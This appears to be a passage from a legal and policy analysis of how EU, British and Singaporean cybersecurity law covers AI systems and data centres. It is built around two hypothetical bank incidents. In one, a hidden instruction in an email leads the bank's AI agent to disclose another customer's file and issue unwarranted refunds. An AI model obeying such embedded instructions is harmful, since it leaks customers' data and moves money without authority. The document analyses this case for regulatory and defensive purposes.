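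The supplier of the agent's model has to ensure adequate protection whether it owns the building or rents machines from a cloud provider. If it rents, it will need contract terms that let it check the provider's protection. This challenges the argument that security duties should follow control, because legislators gave the whole duty to the company that decides where to put the model's weights, even when another company physically secures the building.

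"Adequate" is no more precise than "appropriate", and the article does not adopt any of RAND's security levels. Providers can rely on an EU code of practice to show that they comply. Its signatories commit to protecting their models and physical infrastructure throughout the model's life, except for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model.

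Article 55 helps the bank much less with prompt injection. It requires adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. A supplier could thoroughly test whether its model helps with weapons or large cyberattacks and still sell a model that follows a hidden request for a $400 refund. The mention of circumvented safety measures comes closest to covering Incident B, but a model's safety training does not normally forbid refunds.

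The bank itself is unlikely to come under Article 55. Its credit model is not a general-purpose model because it has one narrow purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, fine-tuning the supplier's language model for the agent would make the bank a model provider only in exceptional cases. The Commission adds that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

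### Cloud and data-centre operators under NIS2

NIS2 covers the lower layers of the AI system for both ordinary customers and advanced developers. Member states had to write the directive into national law by 17 October 2024, but many were late. An implementing regulation sets more uniform technical requirements for cloud and data-centre providers. Each provider answers mainly to the authorities in the country of its main EU establishment.

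These providers must analyse their risks, handle incidents, keep backups, check their own suppliers, deal with vulnerabilities and control access. NIS2 requires an "all-hazards" approach, so a provider has to prepare for fires and power cuts as well as intruders. If an incident severely disrupts a provider's service or does considerable damage to others, the provider must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month.

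NIS2 requires the cloud provider hosting the bank's cluster to keep tenants apart and protect the building, but it does not make the provider responsible for a management page that the bank installed and left open. For financial firms, DORA replaces NIS2's rules on risk management and incident reporting, so the bank follows DORA instead. DORA would also cover a data centre that the bank ran only for itself, since NIS2 covers data-centre services that companies provide to others.

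It is less clear whether NIS2 covers the supplier of the agent's language model. The directive does not list AI developers as a sector, but it does list cloud services, and its definition of these includes on-demand access to a large, shared pool of computing resources. A supplier that answers requests from thousands of customers has such a pool, but those customers only receive a model's answers and do not administer the machines. Regulators in different countries could therefore classify the same service differently, and a supplier outside NIS2 would not have to file these reports.

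### Products under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products with digital elements, from routers to operating systems, that companies supply on the EU market. Manufacturers must assess a product's risks, release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, give it secure default settings and provide security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. Since September 2026 they have also had to report both vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) lists the start of this reporting among the third quarter's main developments.

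The requirement for secure defaults could have prevented Incident A. Cluster management software is sometimes supplied with no login, as Ray was. From December 2027, a manufacturer that supplies such software commercially will have trouble justifying that choice. No product rule can stop the bank from switching off a default login, however. Open-source projects outside commercial activity have lighter duties or none.

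Compliance with the CRA can also count towards Article 15 of the AI Act. Suppose a software company sells banks a credit-scoring program that is both a digital product and a high-risk AI system. The program counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if the program and the company's vulnerability-handling procedures meet the CRA's essential requirements, and the declaration of conformity demonstrates the protection that Article 15 requires. The company still has to prove the program's accuracy and robustness separately.

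This saves the company from preparing two complete sets of evidence, but under the last condition it must still address risks specific to AI. A program with secure updates, encrypted storage and a good login could still learn from poisoned data. The shortcut is unavailable for the example bank's own credit model because the bank does not supply it to anyone. An in-house model and a purchased one could therefore need different paperwork even if they had identical weaknesses.

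The CRA covers remote processing that a product needs to work, such as the server behind a phone app, but a service that customers use over the internet generally falls under NIS2. The agent in the bank's mailbox is probably outside the CRA. If the bank moved the same agent into a mobile app supplied to customers, the CRA could apply to the app and the processing behind it.

### What DORA requires of the bank

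DORA is the only one of these laws that plainly covers the bank's whole AI system. It protects information and communication technology (ICT) assets, defined in Bierecki's quotation as any software or hardware asset in the systems a financial firm uses. The rented cluster, the credit model, the refund tool and the agent all qualify, whether or not they are high-risk under the AI Act.

The bank's directors are ultimately responsible for technology risk and must know enough about it to judge it. The bank must keep a written framework for managing that risk, review it at least yearly and after major incidents, and keep an inventory of its systems and how they depend on each other. It must also limit physical access and "logical" access, meaning access through software, to what approved tasks require. This rule applies both to a server room that too many people can enter and to an AI agent that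 can open every customer's file.

Some duties are stricter for systems that support a "critical or important function", one whose failure would materially damage the bank's finances, its services or its ability to meet its legal obligations. Lending is likely to qualify, so the stricter duties would apply to the credit model. The agent's status is more open to dispute. A supervisor could argue that the agent supports such a function because it can read every account and move money, while the bank might call it a convenience for answering emails. The supervisor would have the stronger case, because a function's importance depends on what could happen if it fails, not on how the bank describes its everyday use.

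At least once a year, the bank must test the systems and applications that support critical functions. Suitable tests under DORA include vulnerability scans, reviews of physical security and source code, scenario-based tests and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in. Firms selected by supervisors must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally every three years. The testers study the attackers a firm is likely to face and imitate them against its live systems, with suppliers taking part where necessary. DORA does not mention prompt injection, but a realistic exercise for the example bank would send the agent emails with hidden instructions as well as scanning the cluster.

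Supervisors have recently pressed firms to use this framework against AI-assisted attacks. According to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026), the three EU-level authorities for banking, insurance and markets called for stronger governance, greater resilience and more consistent supervision. The ECB wanted the chief executives of top banks to set out their plans, as Hodge reported in *ECB wants top bank CEOs to set out plans* (2026). Both interventions concerned the danger from advanced AI models, and a bank could respond to them fully by repairing software faster, without checking its own AI agent's permissions.

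### Contracts and the supplier register

Under DORA, the bank remains fully responsible when it buys technology from a supplier. Before signing a contract for a critical function, the bank must consider whether it could replace the supplier and whether a long chain of subcontractors would prevent proper monitoring. It must also have a plan for leaving the supplier. For the agent, this plan must allow for retesting, because a different language model may respond differently to the same instructions and attacks.

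Every technology contract must describe the service, state where the supplier will provide it and process the data, and protect the data's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The supplier must help with an incident that involves its service, either free or at a price agreed in advance. For critical functions, the contract must also include precise performance targets, rights to inspect and audit, the supplier's participation in threat-led testing, and a transition period if the firm leaves the supplier.

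The contract terms that DORA requires partly solve the problem of suppliers that offer every customer the same standard contract. A bank can no longer lawfully accept a contract for a critical function without audit rights, so a supplier that wants banks as customers has to offer those rights. But DORA does not require the supplier to promise any particular resistance to prompt injection.

The bank must keep a register of its technology contracts and make it available to its supervisor. For services that support critical functions, the register also covers important subcontractors, so the cloud provider that the model supplier uses should appear in it. Supervisors can combine the registers to see which companies many banks depend on.

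### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

The three EU financial authorities used these registers to choose suppliers for direct oversight, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), they applied a prescribed method with four criteria: how a large failure would affect financial services, how important the firms that depend on the supplier are, how much those firms rely on it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. On 18 November 2025 the authorities designated 19 companies or groups. The names, grouped here by main business, come from PwC Legal and RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*

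| Main business | Designated suppliers |
|---|---|
| Cloud and business software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion |
| Telecommunications | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| IT services | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Financial data and software | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk |

The list contains no company whose main business is developing AI models. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 thought such companies would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, indicated that AI companies were interested in joining the regime. The officials did not announce any designation or timetable, so OpenAI and Anthropic remain outside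 the regime. DORA lets a supplier ask for designation, which may appeal to AI companies because a bank's risk department might find an overseen supplier easier to approve.

Google and Microsoft also sell access to language models through their clouds. If the bank buys the agent's model from Google Cloud, its direct supplier is under EU oversight. That is not the case if it buys directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, even when the model runs on a designated company's machines. Overseers may also not examine how a designated cloud company's models respond to hostile text.

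One of the three authorities leads oversight of each designated supplier. It can demand information, investigate, inspect premises and make recommendations. According to RegTech Analyst, suppliers must also name a legal entity as a contact point and pay annual fees. If a supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the lead authority can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months.

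A supplier does not face the penalty merely for rejecting a recommendation. It has 60 days to say that it will comply or explain why it won't, and supervisors can then warn its customers. As a last resort, supervisors can order financial firms to suspend or stop using the service. That power is difficult to use against a large cloud provider, because forcing many banks to leave at once could cause the disruption that the oversight is meant to prevent.

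Oversight may be weaker still when a provider is based outside the EU. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported doubts about how much control EU regulators would have over cloud providers, even when the list includes their EU subsidiaries. Under DORA, financial firms can keep using a designated company from outside the EU only if it sets up a subsidiary there within 12 months of designation. Regulators can question the subsidiary, but engineers at the parent company may still decide how the platform works. The EU authorities have a cooperation agreement with their British counterparts, who run their own regime for critical suppliers.

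### Incident A under EU law

Under EU law, the bank bears most of the responsibility for Incident A, the break-in through the open management page. DORA required the bank to control access, scan for vulnerabilities and plan for recovery, and the cloud provider's platform had worked as intended. The provider's main duty would be to help the bank under the contract. The CRA's rule on secure defaults would apply to the maker of the management software only if it supplied the product after the rule took effect.

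Article 15 does not yet apply to the credit model. When it does, the bank will also have to show that it designed the model to withstand attack. A stolen copy makes this harder, because the thief can test evasion methods on it privately and indefinitely. The bank might have to change the model, and a significant design change would end any exemption for models already in service.

DORA requires the bank to report a major incident to its financial supervisor. An incident is major if it affects critical services and either involves successful malicious access that may lead to data losses or crosses at least two other thresholds. These include more than two hours' downtime for a critical function, costs above €100,000 and effects on more than a tenth of the service's customers. The intruder's access should be enough to make Incident A major, and the nine-hour stoppage also supports that classification.

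The bank must send the first notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of discovering it. It can add details later. New York allows 72 hours. The bank must also tell customers without undue delay if the incident affects their financial interests. Because the intruder took personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a separate report to the data protection authority.

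| Report | Deadline | Incident A | Incident B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial supervisor, first notification | 4 hours after classification as major, normally 24 hours after discovery | Yes | Depends on whether hijacking the agent counts as unauthorised access |
| Financial supervisor, intermediate report | 72 hours after the first notification | Yes | As above |
| Financial supervisor, final report | One month after the intermediate report | Yes | As above |
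| Data protection authority | 72 hours after discovery, unless people are unlikely to be at risk | Yes | Probably |
| People whose data leaked | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high | Probably | Depends on what the reply disclosed |

### Incident B under EU law

No law in this group specifically addresses prompt injection, the cause of Incident B, but DORA's general duties cover it. The bank gave the agent more access than its task required and set no limit on the number of refunds. If the bank never tested the agent with hostile emails, it also tested too little. A supervisor can act on all of these failures without deciding whether the agent is high-risk.

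The bank's duty to report the incident is less clear. One disclosed record and a few refunds are far below the thresholds for affected customers and costs. But a successful malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses can by itself make an incident major. If the sender gained unauthorised access to the bank's systems by steering the agent, the four-hour reporting deadline applies. If the sender only sent an email and the agent used its own valid access, the bank could classify the incident as minor.

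The first interpretation fits the facts better, since the sender used the agent to reach a file he had no right to see. But it would also produce many reports about small losses, which could make more serious ones easier to miss. DORA's classification rules offer a compromise, because minor incidents with the same apparent cause can count together as a major one if they recur within six months and jointly cross the thresholds. The bank can apply this rule only if it recognises that different odd replies had the same cause, which requires logs of what the agent read.

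The supplier of the agent's model would probably have nothing to report to an authority. Nobody stole the model's weights or entered the supplier's data centre, and a wrong refund is far from the serious incidents that Article 55 covers. Yet the same hidden text may work at every other company that uses the model. The bank should tell the supplier, and can also voluntarily notify its financial supervisor of a significant cyber threat, but no one is clearly required to warn the supplier's other customers.

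Supervisors can learn from the incident reports they receive. The first annual report on DORA incidents described technology risk as highly interconnected and international (Walker, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, 2026). But as in New York, supervisors will not learn from these reports about hijackings that firms do not have to report.

### Overlapping duties and the defence of layered rules

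In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament's industry committee, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) concluded that each law is well targeted but together they create significant complexity. The cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI may overlap with the CRA's, and the shortcut for complying with both leaves room for uncertainty because the requirements match only partly. For organisations under NIS2 that develop or use AI, the rules overlap most on incident reporting and supplier management. The complexity may hurt small European companies more than multinationals, which can more easily absorb the cost.

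Graux and colleagues recommend starting with joint guidance, coordinated enforcement and mutual recognition of assessments, then making modest amendments to the laws. In the long term, they want the EU to consolidate its digital legislation. They did not examine DORA, so their findings do not measure the burden on banks. The AI Act gives financial firms some relief. It generally makes the financial supervisor responsible for high-risk systems directly connected with their financial services, and it lets firms meet certain duties, such as parts of quality management, through the governance rules they already follow. Cooley reports that the Omnibus preserved the primary role of sector authorities for financial institutions when it gave the AI Office more power over some AI systems.

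Bierecki defends keeping both the AI Act and DORA because, in his account, they address different categories of risk in the same AI system. For example, the bank's credit model could be highly resistant to attack and still treat applicants unfairly, or it could be fair and accurate but stop working whenever one cloud region fails. Merging the laws would not remove either problem. Bierecki asks how to read them together so that a financial firm does not face two uncoordinated tests of whether its security is good enough.

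Article 15 of the AI Act requires security measures to suit the "relevant circumstances and the risks". DORA's Article 4 requires financial firms to apply its rules in proportion to their size, their overall risk profile, and the nature, scale and complexity of their activities. Bierecki argues that these criteria should help define the "relevant circumstances" under Article 15. Without them, he says, a small firm could face the same high level of safeguards as a global bank and respond by completing checklists instead of dealing with its greatest risks. He accepts that DORA gives no formal legal basis for applying the AI Act proportionately and cannot lower Article 15's minimum standard.

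The proposal would give supervisors a familiar starting point, but a firm's size is a better reason for lighter rules under DORA than under the AI Act. DORA's lighter rules are justified because a small lender's failure is less dangerous to the financial system. But a person wrongly refused credit by a manipulated model is harmed just as much when the lender is small. Bierecki's limit on his argument is meant to protect such people, yet Article 15 of the AI Act sets no measurable minimum that anyone could check a model against. It is safer to use proportionality to decide how much documentation a small firm needs than to justify accepting a model that is easier to poison.

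Layered rules also leave gaps that neither study's approach would close. DORA and Article 15 will both apply to the bank's credit model, while little beyond DORA and a transparency duty applies to the agent. Better coordination would reduce repetition for the credit model but would not add protection for the agent, the system to which an attacker can most easily send text.

### Proposals that could change the duties

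Under the current Cybersecurity Act, companies can obtain voluntary EU security certificates for technology, and a certificate can count towards Article 15 of the AI Act where it covers the same requirements. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised act that would speed up certification and let the EU restrict high-risk suppliers from certain countries in critical sectors. These restrictions would apply to the choice of supplier, so a bank would still have to configure the equipment safely.

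The Commission also announced a Cloud and AI Development Act in 2025, which aims to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. More capacity could make it easier to move the credit model after a failure, if the same few companies do not own all of it. Neither proposal binds the bank unless the Parliament and the Council adopt it.

DORA may need adjustment. The Brussels Times' *EU assesses crypto and cyber resilience laws amid calls for improvement* (2026) reported that the EU's financial services commissioner, Maria Luís Albuquerque, met firms and consumer groups in October to discuss how DORA works in practice. In November 2025, the Commission separately proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several laws, including DORA, NIS2 and the GDPR. After Incident A, the bank could then report through one channel while its engineers were still restoring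 the cluster. The single entry point would not lead the bank to report Incident B if it had classified the hijacking as minor.

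## Separate rules for data centres and AI systems in Britain and Singapore

Britain and Singapore separate infrastructure from applications more sharply than the EU does. Both are making security compulsory for large data centres, while their cybersecurity guidance for companies that build and run AI systems is voluntary. As of early December 2026, neither country's new data-centre duties had started to apply. For now, the example bank's binding duties in both countries come mostly from its financial supervisors.

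### Britain's data-centre bill

In September 2024 the British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, giving them the same status as water and energy. The designation gives operators closer government support in an emergency but imposes no security duties. *Data centres*, a UK government policy paper updated in March 2026, acknowledges that data centres still had no minimum requirements for cybersecurity or resilience.

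The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would create those requirements by extending the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations of 2018, which implemented the EU directive that preceded NIS2. The regulations already apply to cloud services and organisations in energy, transport, health and water, but not to banks. The bill adds data centres with a rated IT load (the power supplied to computing equipment in normal operation) of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the data centre only for itself. A server with eight accelerators can draw about 10 kilowatts, so the bank would need about 1,000 such servers in its own building before the bill applied to it.

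Ofcom, the communications regulator, would enforce the duties. Operators would have to manage risks to the computer systems their service relies on and limit the effects of incidents. The definition of a data-centre service includes power, cooling and physical security, so AI that controls the cooling would come under the same regulator as the building. Ofcom would not have to decide whether the software was a safety component, which an authority applying the EU's AI Act might have to do.

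The government told a parliamentary committee that it set the thresholds to capture the data centres whose disruption could do the most harm, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). Its own main example suggests that size is a rough guide to potential harm. In July 2022, two data centres that a hospital trust ran in its own computer rooms failed in a heatwave, taking down most clinical systems at three hospitals. Few hospitals have computer rooms close to 10 megawatts. The trust already has duties as a health service, but a company outside the listed sectors could have a similar room and no duties. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, proposed letting Ofcom include a data centre of any size if an incident there would probably have a significant impact on the economy or daily life,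 as recorded in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

An operator would have to notify Ofcom within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre. Data centres would also have to report some near misses, because the definition of an incident that applies to them includes events that "could have had" a significant impact. After reporting an incident, they would have to tell the customers it was likely to have harmed. The maximum penalty for serious breaches would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Gowling WLG's *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

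The bill is close to becoming law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords were due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The data-centre duties would start after the bill passes, once ministers have held a consultation and written the necessary secondary legislation, according to the timetable in the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*.

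### Attempts to bring AI into the bill

In an earlier edition of the UK Parliament list, Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the bill's definition of a relevant digital service, the category that includes search engines. She wanted ministers to say whether the definition already covered language models and chatbots. If it didn't, the supplier of the bank's agent could have no duties under the bill unless it also counted as a cloud service.

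In February 2026 Ben Spencer, an opposition spokesman, moved an amendment on incident reporting (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). It would have made a machine-learning failure of a kind new to the sector a factor in judging an incident, even if someone had prevented the harm. That would suit prompt injection, where the first case may do little damage but reveal a weakness that many firms share. The amendment would not have led to a report of Incident B, because the NIS Regulations do not cover banks, but it would have been better suited to a case in which a water company's agent obeyed a hidden instruction.

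In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to the Commons on 12 October, the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026) said that Britain must prepare for serious incidents in which agents act beyond their instructions, and announced a specialist team to respond to major ones. A week later, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled an amendment intended to help it learn how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and consultation are to follow, and any duty on AI companies will depend on that legislation.

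### The AI Cyber Security Code of Practice

Britain's detailed advice on AI systems is in the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in January 2025. The Code is voluntary and has 13 principles covering an AI system from design to disposal. Provisions that use "shall" are requirements a company must meet to claim compliance, while those that use "should" are recommendations.

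The Code assigns most of the work to three roles. A developer creates or adapts a model or system. A system operator deploys one within its own infrastructure. A data custodian controls permissions for the data and maintains its integrity. Two other groups, end-users and people or technologies affected by the system, mainly receive information and protection.

One company can have several roles. The bank has all three for its credit model, because it fine-tunes the model, runs it and controls the loan records. For the agent, the supplier develops the language model, while the bank operates the service and controls the customer data. The bank is arguably also a developer of the agent as a whole, since it wrote the instructions and connected the tools. Allowing these roles to overlap is more realistic than dividing duties between supplier and customer, but the two companies still have to agree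 on who does which tests.

| Principle | Main provisions | Use for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 2: design for security | Give the AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs, and assess their risk | The agent could open only the sender's file |
| 5: protect assets | Keep an inventory, control versions and be able to restore a known good state | The bank could check the credit model after the break-in |
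| 6: secure infrastructure | Control access to models, data and pipelines; separate development environments; plan for incidents | The bank would have had to review who could reach the cluster |
| 9: test | Test before release and before deployment | The bank would try hidden instructions on the finished agent |
| 11: update | Treat a major update as a new version and test it again | The supplier's new model would trigger new tests |
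| 12: monitor | Log system and user actions, and analyse the logs | Repeated refunds to one person could raise an alert |

Principle 6 shows that even a code for AI systems has to cover infrastructure. It also recommends that contracts with cloud providers support the other requirements. It does not cover generators, fire suppression or the layer that keeps a cloud provider's tenants apart. The Code therefore covers the infrastructure that a developer or operator configures, but not most of the building that houses it.

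The European standards body ETSI used the Code as the basis for a technical specification in 2025 and then for a European standard, EN 304 223, published around the start of 2026. The standard keeps the 13 principles and, like the Code, is voluntary. Buyers in different countries can use it as a common text in contracts. The European Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards that support the AI Act, so a bank that follows EN 304 223 does not gain a legal presumption that its credit model meets Article 15.

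### Britain's powers over critical third parties

Financial regulators have a third instrument, aimed at suppliers. According to HM Treasury (2024), it originated in 2021, when the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that growing reliance on a few cloud and other providers could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw them more directly. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 allows the Treasury to designate a supplier as a critical third party if a failure or disruption of its services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it.

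The first designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026. The Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA's) *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. They must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict. They must also follow six broad rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the principles that apply to financial firms. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA share the oversight. They can publicly censure a supplier and, as a last resort, restrict or prohibit its services to financial firms.

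The regime covers only what a designated company provides to the financial sector, as Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* points out, but it can cover that service even when the machines are abroad. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites a cloud outage in October 2025 that affected many financial firms. The outage began in Amazon's northern Virginia region, where Ofcom would have no power over the buildings. Regulators can now ask Amazon how such a failure would affect British banks.

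The EU also oversees all four under DORA, and again none is mainly an AI developer. In January, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the government to designate AI and cloud providers critical to finance. It welcomed the July list and said that specific AI firms might also have to be designated as financial firms use more AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026). For now, OpenAI and Anthropic are outside the British regime too.

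### The two incidents under British rules

The data-centre bill would do little about Incident A, even though the intruder broke into infrastructure. The weak point was the bank's own management page, and a bank that rents machines would not be an operator under the bill. The Code's access-control provisions would have covered the page, but nobody could have penalised the bank for ignoring them.

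The remaining regulators are the PRA and the FCA, whose operational resilience rules require a bank to identify its important business services, set the longest disruption each could tolerate and stay within that limit in severe but plausible conditions. The nine-hour stoppage would exceed a four-hour limit for loan decisions but not a 24-hour one. The bank chooses the limit, though supervisors can challenge it. The theft of records is easier to judge. The bank must tell the financial regulators immediately about matters that could seriously harm customers, and notify the data protection regulator within 72 hours unless the theft is unlikely to put people at risk.

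Incident B is outside the bill. The Code's provisions on permissions deal directly with the agent's excessive access. Financial supervisors could rely on the bank's general duties to have adequate systems and controls, but would have to decide what adequate security for an agent means. They could use the Code as evidence of what a careful firm would have done. The bank's duty to notify supervisors immediately depends on how serious the harm is, so the bank might not report a disclosure to one person unless it recognised that the same weakness exposed every customer.

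### Singapore's two laws for digital infrastructure

Singapore's Cybersecurity Act of 2018 protects computer systems behind essential services, including banking. In May 2024 Parliament amended it to cover "foundational digital infrastructure", meaning cloud computing and data-centre services. The Commissioner of Cybersecurity can designate a major provider if the loss of its service could disrupt a large number of businesses or organisations. A designated provider must supply information, follow codes of practice and report certain incidents. As in Britain's financial regime, the test concerns how many others depend on the provider.

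The government brought parts of the amendment into force in October 2025, including new rules for critical systems owned by outside companies, but left the duties for foundational services until later. In October 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) still described incident reporting under the amended act as a future duty for major data centres.

On 7 October 2026 Singapore's Parliament passed a second law, the Digital Infrastructure Bill, which covers accidents as well as attacks. Operators must prepare for fire, flood, power cuts and misconfigured systems. A data centre needs a foundational digital infrastructure licence if its computing equipment requires at least 10 megawatts, and a cloud provider needs one if its revenue from users in Singapore has averaged more than S$100 million a year over three years. Lee reports that about two-thirds of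 the country's 70 data centres cross the thresholds.

On 14 October 2023, the cooling failed at an Equinix data centre in Singapore, disrupting services at DBS and Citibank. The banks' backup sites did not take over fully, and about 2.5 million payments and cash-machine transactions failed. A law limited to cyberattacks would not have covered this accident. After a series of disruptions that year, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, barred DBS from buying new businesses for six months. It had no equivalent power over Equinix.

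Licence holders will have to notify the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) of prescribed cybersecurity incidents and service disruptions. If the same event also falls under the Cybersecurity Act, IMDA will be the main contact and will share the information with the Cyber Security Agency (CSA), so that two authorities do not ask for similar reports during an attack. IMDA can fine a company up to S$1 million or 10% of its turnover in Singapore. The reporting deadlines and technical requirements have yet to be set in secondary legislation and codes of practice. Singapore's government may also require operators to notify users, which Britain's bill would require from the start of its reporting regime.

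### Singapore's guidance on AI systems and agents

CSA published its *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* in October 2024, with a companion guide to practical measures. Both are voluntary. Like the British Code, the guidelines follow a system through five stages, from planning to disposal. They advise system owners to assess risks before they build, check their suppliers, protect models and data, and monitor inputs and outputs. They also cover the security of the environments where companies develop and deploy AI, so here too the advice on applications includes some infrastructure.

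In October 2025 CSA opened a consultation on an addendum about agents. The draft recommends mapping an agent's workflow and following untrusted data through it to the points where the agent can act. For the example agent, one path runs from the mailbox through the model to the customer records and back out in a reply. Another runs from the mailbox through the model to the refund tool. In Incident B, neither path had a check independent of the model. With the map, the bank would have seen where to put one, such as ordinary code that compares the file the agent requests with the sender's identity.

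This method covers infrastructure and applications together because it follows the data. The overnight agent with administrator rights would appear on the map as a path from a loan applicant's document to the cluster's network settings. A bank that listed its servers and AI applications separately could miss that connection.

MAS consulted on its *Guidelines on AI Risk Management* from November 2025 to January 2026. The draft applies to all financial institutions and includes generative AI and agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. Higher-rated uses would have stronger controls covering data, human oversight, suppliers, cybersecurity, testing and changes. Boards and senior managers would be responsible for these arrangements. Firms would have 12 months to adapt after MAS issued the final version.

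The rating could reflect the risk of the agent that EU law leaves off its high-risk list, because the agent's access to files and money would count towards its possible impact. The guidelines would not be law, and breaching them would not be an offence, but MAS can consider a firm's failure to follow its guidelines when it assesses the firm's risk management. A bank should check whether CSA and MAS have issued final versions before relying on either draft's wording.

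### The two incidents under Singapore's rules

Like Britain's, Singapore's new infrastructure laws would not cover the bank in Incident A, because a bank needs no licence to rent a cluster. MAS has stronger tools because its notices on technology risk and cyber hygiene are binding, unlike its guidelines. They require a bank to secure administrator accounts, restrict network traffic and use multi-factor authentication for accounts that can reach customer information over the internet. A bank that exposed a management page leading to loan records would probably breach more than one of these duties.

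The notices also limit unplanned downtime to four hours in any 12 months for each critical system, meaning one whose failure would significantly disrupt the bank or materially affect its service to customers. The bank would have broken that limit if the credit model was part of such a system. It might argue that the model was not, if it could return to manual assessment. The bank must notify MAS within one hour of discovering a serious incident and normally send an analysis of the cause within 14 days. If it decides that a theft of personal data is notifiable, it must also report the theft to the data protection regulator within three days of that decision.

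In Incident B, the bank would have useful advice from CSA but little specific law to follow. Its binding duty to protect customer information would still apply, so MAS could ask why the agent had access to every file. The one-hour report covers incidents that severely and widely affect operations or materially affect service, and one misdirected reply would rarely qualify. The data protection rules require a report if the disclosure is likely to cause significant harm, even to one person. If the agent revealed only a few card purchases, the authorities might never hear of it.

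### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | Binding force | Who is responsible | Reporting time | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, data centres | Not yet law | Operators above 1 MW, or 10 MW for a company's own use | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Britain: AI Code and EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Developers, system operators, data custodians | None | None |
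| Britain: critical third parties | Binding since July 2026 on four suppliers | The designated supplier | In stages, for major incidents | Censure, or limits on serving financial firms |
| Britain: PRA and FCA rules | Binding | The bank | Immediately, for serious matters | Fine with no fixed maximum |
| Singapore: Cybersecurity Act, foundational infrastructure | Passed in 2024; duties not yet started | Designated cloud and data-centre providers | To be set | Fine |
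| Singapore: Digital Infrastructure Bill | Passed in October 2026; details to follow | Licence holders | To be set | Up to S$1 million or 10% of Singapore turnover |
| Singapore: CSA guidelines | Voluntary; agent addendum consulted on in 2025 | The system's owner | None | None |
| Singapore: MAS AI guidelines | Consultation draft of November 2025; not law even when final | The financial firm | None | No direct penalty |
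| Singapore: MAS technology notices | Binding | The financial firm | 1 hour, for serious incidents | Fine of up to S$1 million |

### Why infrastructure duties are binding and AI guidance is not

A law for data centres is easier to write than one for AI applications. Legislators can define a data centre by its electricity supply, and inspectors can find it. There are also few operators, and the UK government reports that ten companies earn 80% of the British industry's revenue and control two-thirds of its working capacity. Officials estimate that the whole bill will cost less than £150 million a year. AI applications have no comparable measure of size, and any company with an AI office assistant may be running one.

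Harm to others also matters. When a data centre fails, its customers can lose far more than the operator does, so the operator has too little reason to pay for better protection. Companies that run AI applications bear more of their own losses, as the bank in Incident B did when it paid for the refunds. That argument has a limit, though, because the disclosure also harmed the other customer, who had no say in the agent's permissions.

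Regulators also know more about what to require of data centres. An order to install a second power supply is clear, whereas no company could comply with an order to make a language model immune to prompt injection. This is a good reason not to legislate for a fixed level of resistance, but a weaker reason to keep all security measures for AI applications voluntary. Inspectors can check whether a company has limited an agent's permissions, logged its actions and tested it, and the Code already phrases these measures as requirements. The EU chose binding security duties for some AI systems in Article 15 of its AI Act, though the wording is vague.

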